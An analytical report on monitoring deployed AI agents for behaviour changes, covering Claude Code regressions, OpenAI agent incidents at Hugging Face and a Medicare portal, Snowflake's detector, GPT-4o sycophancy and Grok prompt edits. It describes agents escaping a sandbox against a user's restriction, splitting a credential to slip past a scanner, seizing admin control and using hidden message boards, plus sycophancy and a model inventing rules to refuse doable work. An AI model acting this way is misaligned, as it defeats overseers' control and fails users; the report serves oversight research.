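The first two measures are computed from the tool calls, so they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. They also change fast enough for an early alarm. By the delay formula, detecting a rise from 6.2% to 24.2% takes about 55 edits, less than a day's work at the pace of early February. A real monitor would need more edits, because those within one session resemble each other. Still, a simple daily count could have shown the change weeks before anyone analysed the logs.

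The analysis could not have shown that Claude Code was responsible, because the users' own work changed during the same weeks. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time on two systems, and in early March they ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Writing new code may require less reading than repairing old code, so a different mix of tasks could lower the ratio of reads to edits without any change in the agent. The baseline is also small, with about 1,160 edits against almost 15,000 in the last period, and most of the January logs were gone because Claude had deleted them. Comparing the same kind of task in the same project before and after would have been a fairer test.

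The report also contains counting errors. Vanik and Laurenzo's setup included a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and made the agent continue. The report gives 173 such interventions after 8 March and none before, but its daily counts add up to 176 and its category counts to 149. The absence of earlier interventions is weak evidence of a change, because the users added each phrase after an incident in which the agent had tried to stop.

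The report's main explanation is that the model was reasoning less. Between 5 and 12 March, Claude Code gradually stopped showing the model's reasoning. Each hidden block still carried a signature, a string whose length had correlated closely with the length of the reasoning (0.97) while both were visible. From signature lengths, the report estimates that the median reasoning block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, before any reasoning was hidden, and to about 600 afterwards. The estimate of 600 is sound only if signature length had the same relationship to reasoning length after the text was hidden.

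On 23 April Anthropic published its own findings in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which supports some of the report's conclusions better than others.

| Conclusion from the logs | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March | Agrees |
| Reduced reasoning was a cause | Agrees in part: a lower default from 4 March and a bug from 26 March that discarded earlier reasoning |
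| The decline began in mid-February | Gives no cause before 4 March |
| The decline followed the hiding of reasoning | Mentions a change in display, but not as a cause |
| Reasoning varied with the load on the servers | Disagrees: the API and the servers behind it were unaffected |

InfoQ (2026) likewise found that the symptoms matched closely but that not every claim was confirmed. The largest mismatch is the February decline in reads per edit, from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, which came before the first change that Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic had also released a new model, Opus 4.6, in Claude Code that month, so the baseline may include work by its predecessor. The lower default may not explain the March figures either, because it affected only sessions where the user had not chosen a setting.

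Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny (bcherny) suggested a further cause in a reply to another user on Hacker News. He said that five of that user's sessions had requested high effort throughout, yet the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts. He suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Anthropic's published account does not list this among its three causes.

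### Narrowing down the cause

Outsiders can sometimes rule out a cause by comparing services. The logprob study recorded a change in GPT-4o on Azure between June and December 2025, but none in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's endpoint. If both hosts were serving the same version, the change came from Azure. The study does not report whether they were, and customers have no reliable way to find out.

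Running an endpoint test alongside a coding tracker would distinguish model changes from harness changes in much the same way. All three faults that Anthropic acknowledged were in the software around the model, so a test of the API should have shown no change, while results on a large enough set of tasks run through Claude Code got worse. An outsider with both results could have said that the harness had probably changed, and in which week. They would still have needed a release note or an admission from Anthropic to learn that the cause was a default setting or a line in the system prompt.

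## Field measurements by companies watching their own agents

Companies that run agents have records that outsiders lack, such as the agent's full reasoning, every tool call and the logs of the machines involved. In 2026 OpenAI and Snowflake, a US data-management company, published some findings from their records. The reports describe real work, but most of the cases concern agents that went beyond their instructions, which an agent can do from its first day without any change in its behaviour.

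### Which agents OpenAI's monitors covered

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to Snowflake, OpenAI looks for sequences of actions inconsistent with the user's intent. OpenAI adds that its monitors read the agents' chain of thought, in its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The monitoring had focused more on internal programming than on research workloads such as training runs and tests.

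The intrusion came from research workloads in which OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents ran without the system prompt that customers' agents receive and without the second model that can review risky tool calls. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. Monitoring results from staff's coding agents are therefore a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a bare test harness.

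After the intrusion, OpenAI began extending its monitors to training and evaluation, aiming to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they have to pause the training run. The first 30 minutes run from detection, so the target does not limit how long the behaviour can go undetected. The monitors also rely partly on written reasoning, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on such reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

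### Why a sequence can show what no single action shows

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model, saw behaviour that its tests had missed, and paused the model's use.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often looked for a way round it. In one case, a user told the model to post its results on a benchmark only to Slack, while the benchmark's own instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, and then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but no alarm after the posting could have undone its effects, because other participants had already seen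 it and six later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked the first attempt after detecting a login credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the whole credential never appeared in what the scanner checked. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model wrote openly in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was avoiding the scanner.

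The shop could have the same problem. Its software blocks any refund above 200 euros. Suppose the assistant tries to refund 380 euros, is blocked, and then pays two refunds of 190 euros on the same order. A check on single payments approves both because each is under the limit. A monitor that reads the whole sequence detects that the two payments add up to the blocked refund.

Ordinary code could add up the refunds on each order, but only after somebody has thought of this trick. The agent's behaviour after a blocked call is a more general signal. Suppose the assistant used to try another route after 10% of blocked calls, and a model update raises that to 50%. The evidence per blocked call is D = 0.51, and the delay formula gives about 18 blocked calls before an alarm. The shop would still have to define what counts as another route, and asking an employee for approval should not count.

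OpenAI's new monitor checks each session as it unfolds for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, and trained the model to retain them better. The company then restored limited internal access to the model.

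Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low-severity. It does not report the number of sessions, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. OpenAI drew on incidents like these when it built the safeguards, so the replay probably overstates how well they would work on a new kind of failure. The severity ratings would also benefit from independent review. One miss rated low-severity was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out.

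OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. This is stronger evidence the more sessions there were. If none of n sessions contains a serious case, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 sessions and 0.01% for 30,000. This calculation assumes that the monitor would have caught every case.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

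Snowflake published counts, which OpenAI's July account lacks. Its detector reconstructs the sequence of an agent's goals, decisions and actions from the trace and flags sessions that look dangerous. Snowflake ran it on a snapshot of internal data and reviewed 610 flagged sessions, checking the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of permission and the outcome.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
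|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was therefore about 3%. Reviewers read 29 sessions for each confirmed case. Even if all 28 open cases were real, precision would be only 8%. Most of the flagged activity was legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks.

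Low precision does not mean that the detector is careless. Let r be the share of all sessions that are bad (the base rate), s the share of bad sessions that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Then

precision = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r)).

Suppose 40 of 100,000 sessions are bad. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 36. If it also flags 1% of the 99,960 harmless sessions, that adds about 1,000 false alarms, so precision (the share of flagged sessions that are bad) is 36/1,036, or 3.5%. Precision is this low because there are 2,499 harmless sessions for each bad one. It would rise to just over a quarter if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, or if the detector stayed the same and ten times as many sessions were bad.

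The rates in this example are invented. Snowflake does not state how many sessions its detector examined or how many bad ones it missed, and other combinations of rates could produce 3%. It cautions that the results do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions. Elsewhere it mentions 98.2% accuracy for fast decision models, but accuracy is a weak measure when bad sessions are as rare as in this example, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate.

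Snowflake built the detector to find people who misuse agents, and warns against treating it as a general detector of agents that misbehave. In some confirmed cases, an agent did exceed its apparent instructions, but Snowflake does not say how many.

The raw number of flags would also be a poor drift signal. Suppose the detector raises 610 flags a week, of which 21 are real, and the real cases then double. The total would rise to 631, but it normally varies by about 25 from week to week, so nobody would notice. The number of confirmed cases would rise from 21 to 42, well beyond its usual variation of less than five. This change is visible only if somebody reviews the flags every week and applies the same standard each time.

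For each run, Snowflake's design freezes the data, prompts, choice of models and policy settings, so a later difference cannot come from an unnoticed edit to the detector. It also records parser errors and empty responses as failures. Counting them as harmless sessions would make a broken detector look like an improvement in the agents.

Low precision would create a lot of work for staff under a rule like OpenAI's. If OpenAI's alarms were false as often as Snowflake's, staff would have to review 28 harmless runs for every bad one, and either clear each run within half an hour or pause it. OpenAI pages staff around the clock only for the most severe alerts, which should reduce the load, but a tired engineer working at night may still dismiss a real alarm too quickly after many false ones.

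### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In three incidents between May and July 2026, agents took actions beyond their task on other organisations' systems. OpenAI has acknowledged two of the incidents, and outside researchers attribute the third to OpenAI's agents.

| Incident | Began | First noticed | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to a German wiki | 24 May | 2 June, by a moderator | 9 days | The wiki's own pages |
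| Access to the Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | Up to 54 days | Stored records of agent runs |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days for OpenAI | A security alert, then a comparison of both companies' findings |

The wiki was a dormant site for software developers. According to Willison, a moderator began removing the agents' posts on 2 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and activity fell to zero on 22 June. Fortune (2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that the edits stopped after visitors with links to the company had viewed the site. The researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had probably found the activity and stopped it. If so, the company took about four weeks to stop the agents, while a volunteer moderator had begun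 removing their posts after nine days.

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a search through the records of billions of runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began this search after the Hugging Face intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents that a minister released to parliament.

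It took up to 54 days to find the access, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to email the agency that runs the portal. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline five days later, 88 days after the access. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before sending the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the access "might not have been discovered" without the email.

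OpenAI could find the access in August only because it had kept the records from June. Storing every run makes late discovery possible, but searching the records is expensive. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI's models were going through about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

OpenAI had seen related behaviour more than six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, so detection in that case may not have been as fast as it looks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as a message board, and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a security test that were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had broken down, responders found that agents had taken administrator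 control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again.

OpenAI already had the evidence, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant, so a more sensitive detector would not have solved this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company now admits some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion, which is less warning than its own staff had already given it.

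The alert on 19 July concerned other activity, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe.

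On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Agents that can reach those credentials might also be able to interfere with the tool's records. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 13:00.

### Had the agents changed, or had nobody looked?

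OpenAI's later reviews point to a real change in the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The reviewers searched the chain of thought from one of the training runs that produced the model and found that it probed systems outside its task more often as training went on. In some cases it received a reward after doing so, which made the behaviour more likely.

The same reviews also measured unauthorised communication between agents. Its overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. A monitor tracking only the overall rate could easily have missed this rise, which separate counts for each level of severity would have shown if they had been kept at the time.

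The mix of tasks also mattered. The security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A company that added more impossible tasks to a test could see far more misconduct from an unchanged model, which is another example of the attribution problem.

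OpenAI found the Medicare access in stored runs, but a single case cannot show that the rate of such behaviour has changed. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so it may have behaved this way from the start. Either way, a fixed rule, such as stopping any agent that keeps trying to enter a site after a refusal, could have caught it that night.

### Who checks the figures

Most of these numbers come from the company whose agents misbehaved. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the intrusion but excludes the observation in May, the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and the response on 19 July. Readers therefore depend largely on OpenAI's own account of why it did not act sooner.

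The number of cases a company has in a collection of incidents also depends on how much it publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 24, and an OpenAI blog post accounts for the other three. Because the companies may differ in how much they publish, these counts can't be used to compare how often their agents misbehave. METR adds that the public descriptions often contain too little detail to grade a case with confidence.

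An organisation affected by an agent's actions can independently check what the agent did. After OpenAI's email, the Australian agency searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported. But this works only when the organisation knows that something happened and has kept its logs.

Outside evaluators based at the company, like the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, could see which alerts staff had dismissed and the total number of sessions from which each published count was drawn. They could also find out when an employee first reported a problem, which people without that access may learn only from a parliamentary inquiry.

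Estimating how many bad sessions a monitor misses would still be hard. In the example with 100,000 sessions, the detector missed four bad ones. An evaluator who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions would have about a 4% chance of finding at least one of those four.

Staging incidents would work better. Evaluators could insert 50 harmless imitations of misconduct into normal work and count how many the monitor catches. If it caught 45, its true catch rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 78% and 97%. Evaluators could also measure the time from the staged action until somebody stops the run, if the on-call staff did not know which day to expect it.

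## Case reports: behaviour changes that users reported first

A real fault tests a company's monitoring much as a staged one does, if the company later publishes when the fault began and when somebody noticed it. Anthropic published these details in September 2025 and again in April 2026. In both cases, users complained before the company knew what was wrong.

### August and September 2025: three serving faults

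Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs the company's Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when a router mistakenly started sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers being prepared for inputs of up to a million tokens. Those servers gave worse answers. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After engineers made a routine load-balancing change on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

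A conversation that reached a wrong server usually stayed there, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

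The history of the third fault began in December 2024, when engineers found that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates because parts of the system calculated with different numerical precision and ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 after rewriting the code, because they believed the rewrite had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, and it could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported problems consistent with the fault.

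Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not start investigating until late that month. It deployed a fix for the router on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. On 9 September it told customers on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that a fix was out and the incident was resolved. According to the later postmortem, the fix was not fully rolled out on the company's own platform until 16 September.

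### Why the company's own checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the system, and gives the change to a small canary group. Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A programming agent that writes a syntax error can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. The task still counts as solved, although the user waited longer and paid for more tokens.

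Faults that affect few requests also barely change an average. Suppose half of all tasks normally succeed, and misrouting a request lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 points, and the delay formula gives about 1.8 million tasks before an alarm. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and the alarm comes after about 4,500 tasks. A canary comparison is also poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change, which looked like routine server maintenance.

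Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read customers' conversations, particularly those that customers have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore could not examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. People rarely report good answers, so the conversations the engineers could read were a skewed sample, and complaints alone could not give them a failure rate.

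Other remedies would leave those rules in place. Software can record the server type, the number of tokens and the share of unexpected characters for every request without anyone reading the text. The router's mistake would have been visible in the record of server types. Users can also share a session through Claude Code's bug-report command or the thumbs-down button, and Anthropic says such reports helped it isolate the faults.

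Afterwards, the company promised evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, continuous evaluations on its production systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private data. It had already added a test for stray characters to its release process.

### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Within six months, Claude Code's users were complaining again. According to Anthropic, all three causes this time were in the harness, and the model's API worked normally throughout.

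On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results and much shorter waits. A message in the product explained the change, but users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days.

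The second change, on 26 March, concerned sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic normally keeps a processed copy of a conversation in a cache, so that the next request costs less, and deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. Since a resumed session needed full processing anyway, engineers decided to drop its old reasoning once, when it resumed. The code instead dropped old reasoning on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The agent could still see which files it had edited, but it increasingly lost track of why. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning about the current step. Each deletion also made the conversation differ from the cached copy, which probably explains why some users used up their allowance unusually fast.

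Anthropic fixed this fault on 10 April, after 15 days. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by staff had all missed it. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Idle sessions, which the report calls a corner case, are normal for some users. Willison counted 11 of his own on the day he read the report and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in fresh ones.

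The third change shipped on 16 April with a new model, Opus 4.7. Engineers added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100, to make the model less wordy. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

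Anthropic published its findings on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. Nolan (2026) had reported the backlash nine days earlier in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, and some users told the company they felt "gaslit" (Fortune, 2026). LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident more than a detailed explanation weeks later. It also describes all three changes as silent, but Anthropic had announced the first one in the product.

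Users could not easily confirm the fixes either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who reported that brevity instructions were still in the system prompt after the reversal. The user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which differs from the wording Anthropic withdrew, so it may belong to another instruction. If Anthropic had published a hash of the system prompt with each release, users could have confirmed that the prompt had changed. With the full text, they could have checked whether the withdrawn instruction was gone.

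### Which features would have exposed the six faults

The following comparison is an analysis based on the published descriptions of the faults. Neither company reports nor outside researchers have tested it.

An outsider who sent Sonnet 4 one reference input an hour would have received 24 replies a day. With 0.8% of requests going to a wrong server, they could expect about 0.2 replies a day from one (24 × 0.008), and none on roughly five days in six. The 16% share applied to a single hour, so they would have had to send all 24 requests within that hour to expect about four.

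Four bad replies might still not trigger an alarm. The rule that Chauvin and colleagues applied to commercial endpoints requires an average logprob shift above 1.0. If 16% of replies come from wrong servers, each of those replies would have to shift by more than 6, a change in probability by a factor of about 500. Counting unusual replies would suit this kind of fault better than averaging the shifts.

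Anthropic could have found the misrouting much faster by recording the server type with each request. Suppose 0.01% of short requests normally reach a long-context server. By the delay formula, detecting a rise to 0.8% would take about 340 requests, which a large provider handles very quickly.

Reference inputs sent to the bare model would have missed all three faults of 2026, but the harness's records should have changed on the day of each release. The default setting and the hash of the system prompt changed immediately. In resumed sessions, each request would have contained fewer earlier reasoning blocks, and cache misses would have risen. If misses in those sessions rose from 5% of requests to 90% (invented figures), an alarm would go off after about four requests.

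In the table, "yes" means that the feature would probably have shown a difference within about a day.

| Feature | Misrouted requests | Stray characters | Lost tokens | Lower reasoning default | Deleted reasoning | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings on every run | Yes, with server type | Release date only | Release date only | Yes | Release date only | Yes |
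| Traces compared with a baseline | No | Yes, with a character check | Unlikely | Yes, in reasoning tokens | Yes, in retained reasoning and cache misses | Yes, in text length |
| Reference inputs to the bare model | Unlikely at 0.8%, possible at 16% | Possible | Possible | No | No | No |
| Reference tasks through the harness | Unlikely at 0.8%, possible at 16% | Possible | Possible | Yes, in reasoning tokens | Only with an hour's pause | Yes, in text length |
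| Canary release | Unlikely | Yes, with a character check | Unlikely | Yes, in reasoning tokens | Yes, in cache misses | Yes, in text length |
| Tool gateway records | No | No | No | Possible, in fewer file reads | Possible, in repeated calls | Unlikely |
| Scoring of live runs | Only near 16% | Possible | Possible | Slow | Possible, in resumed sessions | Slow |

The defences against the third fault of 2025, which made the system lose probable tokens, are the weakest. A dedicated check that compared the exact and approximate calculations on a sample of requests could have caught it, but somebody would first have had to suspect the approximation. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method.

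The table benefits from hindsight, because the right measurement is easy to choose once the fault is known. Some of the records probably existed already. Anthropic writes that it manages its use of the cache carefully, yet it needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deleted reasoning. Anthropic also knew that it had lowered the default, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Only measuring their work or asking them could have revealed that.

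### Later tests of Anthropic's promises

The 2026 faults only partly tested what Anthropic had promised in 2025. Continuous evaluations on the model's servers do not cover a harness that deletes reasoning before a request reaches the servers. The evaluations may have helped rule out a server fault, since Anthropic says it immediately confirmed that the servers were unaffected, though it doesn't explain how. The company began investigating in early March, within days of the first change, whereas in 2025 it did not investigate reports from early August until late that month. As in 2025, internal evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problem, and users' specific examples led engineers to the causes.

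After April, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the same version of Claude Code as customers, to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it edits the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually after a waiting period. It also improved its automated code review. When engineers gave the review tool the faulty code along with the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the fault but Opus 4.6 did not.

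In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers. People learned of this from the model's system card, which *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes. The card disclosed that safeguards would limit the model's help with developing advanced language models without notifying the user. The methods could include altering the prompt or steering the model's activations. Developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it withdrew the hidden measures, as *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports. The measures had been active for two days and affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). The usual reference inputs would have missed the limits because they applied only to certain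 subjects.

That episode influenced how people saw the next one. In November 2026, users again claimed that Claude was sabotaging their work, especially on machine learning. Some cited the model's own confession. Breunig argues that such an apology is not evidence of anything because, as РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* reports, the model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if it made the right decision.

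Anthropic's spokesman, Edwin Arbus, blamed excessive caution. He said that in long sessions Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it can do. Older models did this as well. He asked affected users to send their session identifiers, which lets engineers look at specific cases with the user's consent.

Anthropic had found a related problem in its own tests of Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with the current Fable 5.2. According to the iXBT article, the system card shows that Mythos left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. By the delay formula, a rise from 4% to 10% takes about 275 sessions to detect, so one user's sessions in an afternoon cannot establish it. These complaints are a poor test of the April promises because they followed the release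 of a new model whose weaknesses Anthropic had partly documented, and nobody has traced them to an unnoticed edit of the harness.

### OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update

Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged anger and urged people to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported even delusions. OpenAI watched early use for two days, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

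The warning had been there before the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each of its checks had shown:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

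OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the experts' unease, but the ratings were a poor check on this update. Its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which the company thinks helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy back. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in it. A larger trial would only have made the same result more precise.

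Outsiders tried to find the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the reversal and compared the two. That comparison could show OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt, but not what had happened in training.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a release over behavioural problems even if user ratings looked good. It also said it would announce small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Later evidence on sycophancy is discouraging, though thin. The ChatGPT-5 endpoint, which Kirgis and colleagues used for comparison, had poor results in August 2025, but these came from conversations with simulated delusional users, so they do not show that the new release tests failed on ordinary use.

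### Grok's altered instructions

Users of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, found changes in its instructions within hours because the effects appeared in public posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes the incidents. In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation, and found an instruction to ignore sources that named Elon Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer said an employee had added it and the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

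On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI admitted in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the change had bypassed its review. Users noticed the fault, which ended after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

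Less than eight weeks after those promises, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the language model, that had been active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in other people's posts. The monitoring team may have noticed the problem that day, but it did not stop the posts quickly.

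Publishing the prompts also failed to reveal the change. A sentence that xAI blamed for the posts told Grok not to fear offending people, but Willison found that it was missing from the published history. xAI was copying prompts to the public site by hand. To catch such a change, software has to hash the full text that the model receives, after all other code has added to it, because a hash of the approved file would have stayed the same.

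The published prompts were still useful to reporters. The New York Times put 41 fixed political questions to Grok through its developer endpoint, using the system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Since only the prompt varied, the reporters could attribute the shift to the instructions. A business version without those instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that a monitor testing the endpoint without the system prompts would have missed the changes on X. xAI made and published further prompt edits after July, but these don't show whether the company would now catch an unapproved edit.

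### Changes that nobody noticed

Every case here became public because somebody complained, looked or read a document, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how many changes go unnoticed. Some of their details suggest that it does happen. Anthropic found the brevity instruction while searching for the causes of other complaints, and the instruction might have lasted far longer than four days if it had been the only fault that spring. The router misdirected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks before an unrelated change made the problem twenty times worse. Without that change, the complaints might never have stood out.

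Complaints also depend on whether users notice a change and mind it. A programmer who sees a bad edit can correct it at once, but in an automated pipeline the damage may not appear until three tasks later, as a user quoted by InfoQ warned. People seldom complain about a change they enjoy. The shop's customers would be unlikely to report that its assistant had begun to give refunds too readily, just as GPT-4o's trial users did not object to being flattered.

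A company that uses two separate methods to find changes can estimate how many both have missed. Suppose that in one year users report ten real changes and automatic monitoring finds eight, including four that users also reported. Monitoring has then caught 40% of the changes that users found. If it catches the same share of all changes, there were 20 in total. Users and monitoring together found 14, so both missed six. The true number is probably higher, because both methods are likely to catch conspicuous changes and miss subtle ones.

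## Surveys and legal rules: who monitors, how often, and at what cost

To find changes that users don't report, a company has to monitor its agents itself. Surveys give a rough idea of how many companies do this, though firms that sell monitoring products or advice run most of these surveys.

### What companies say about their monitoring

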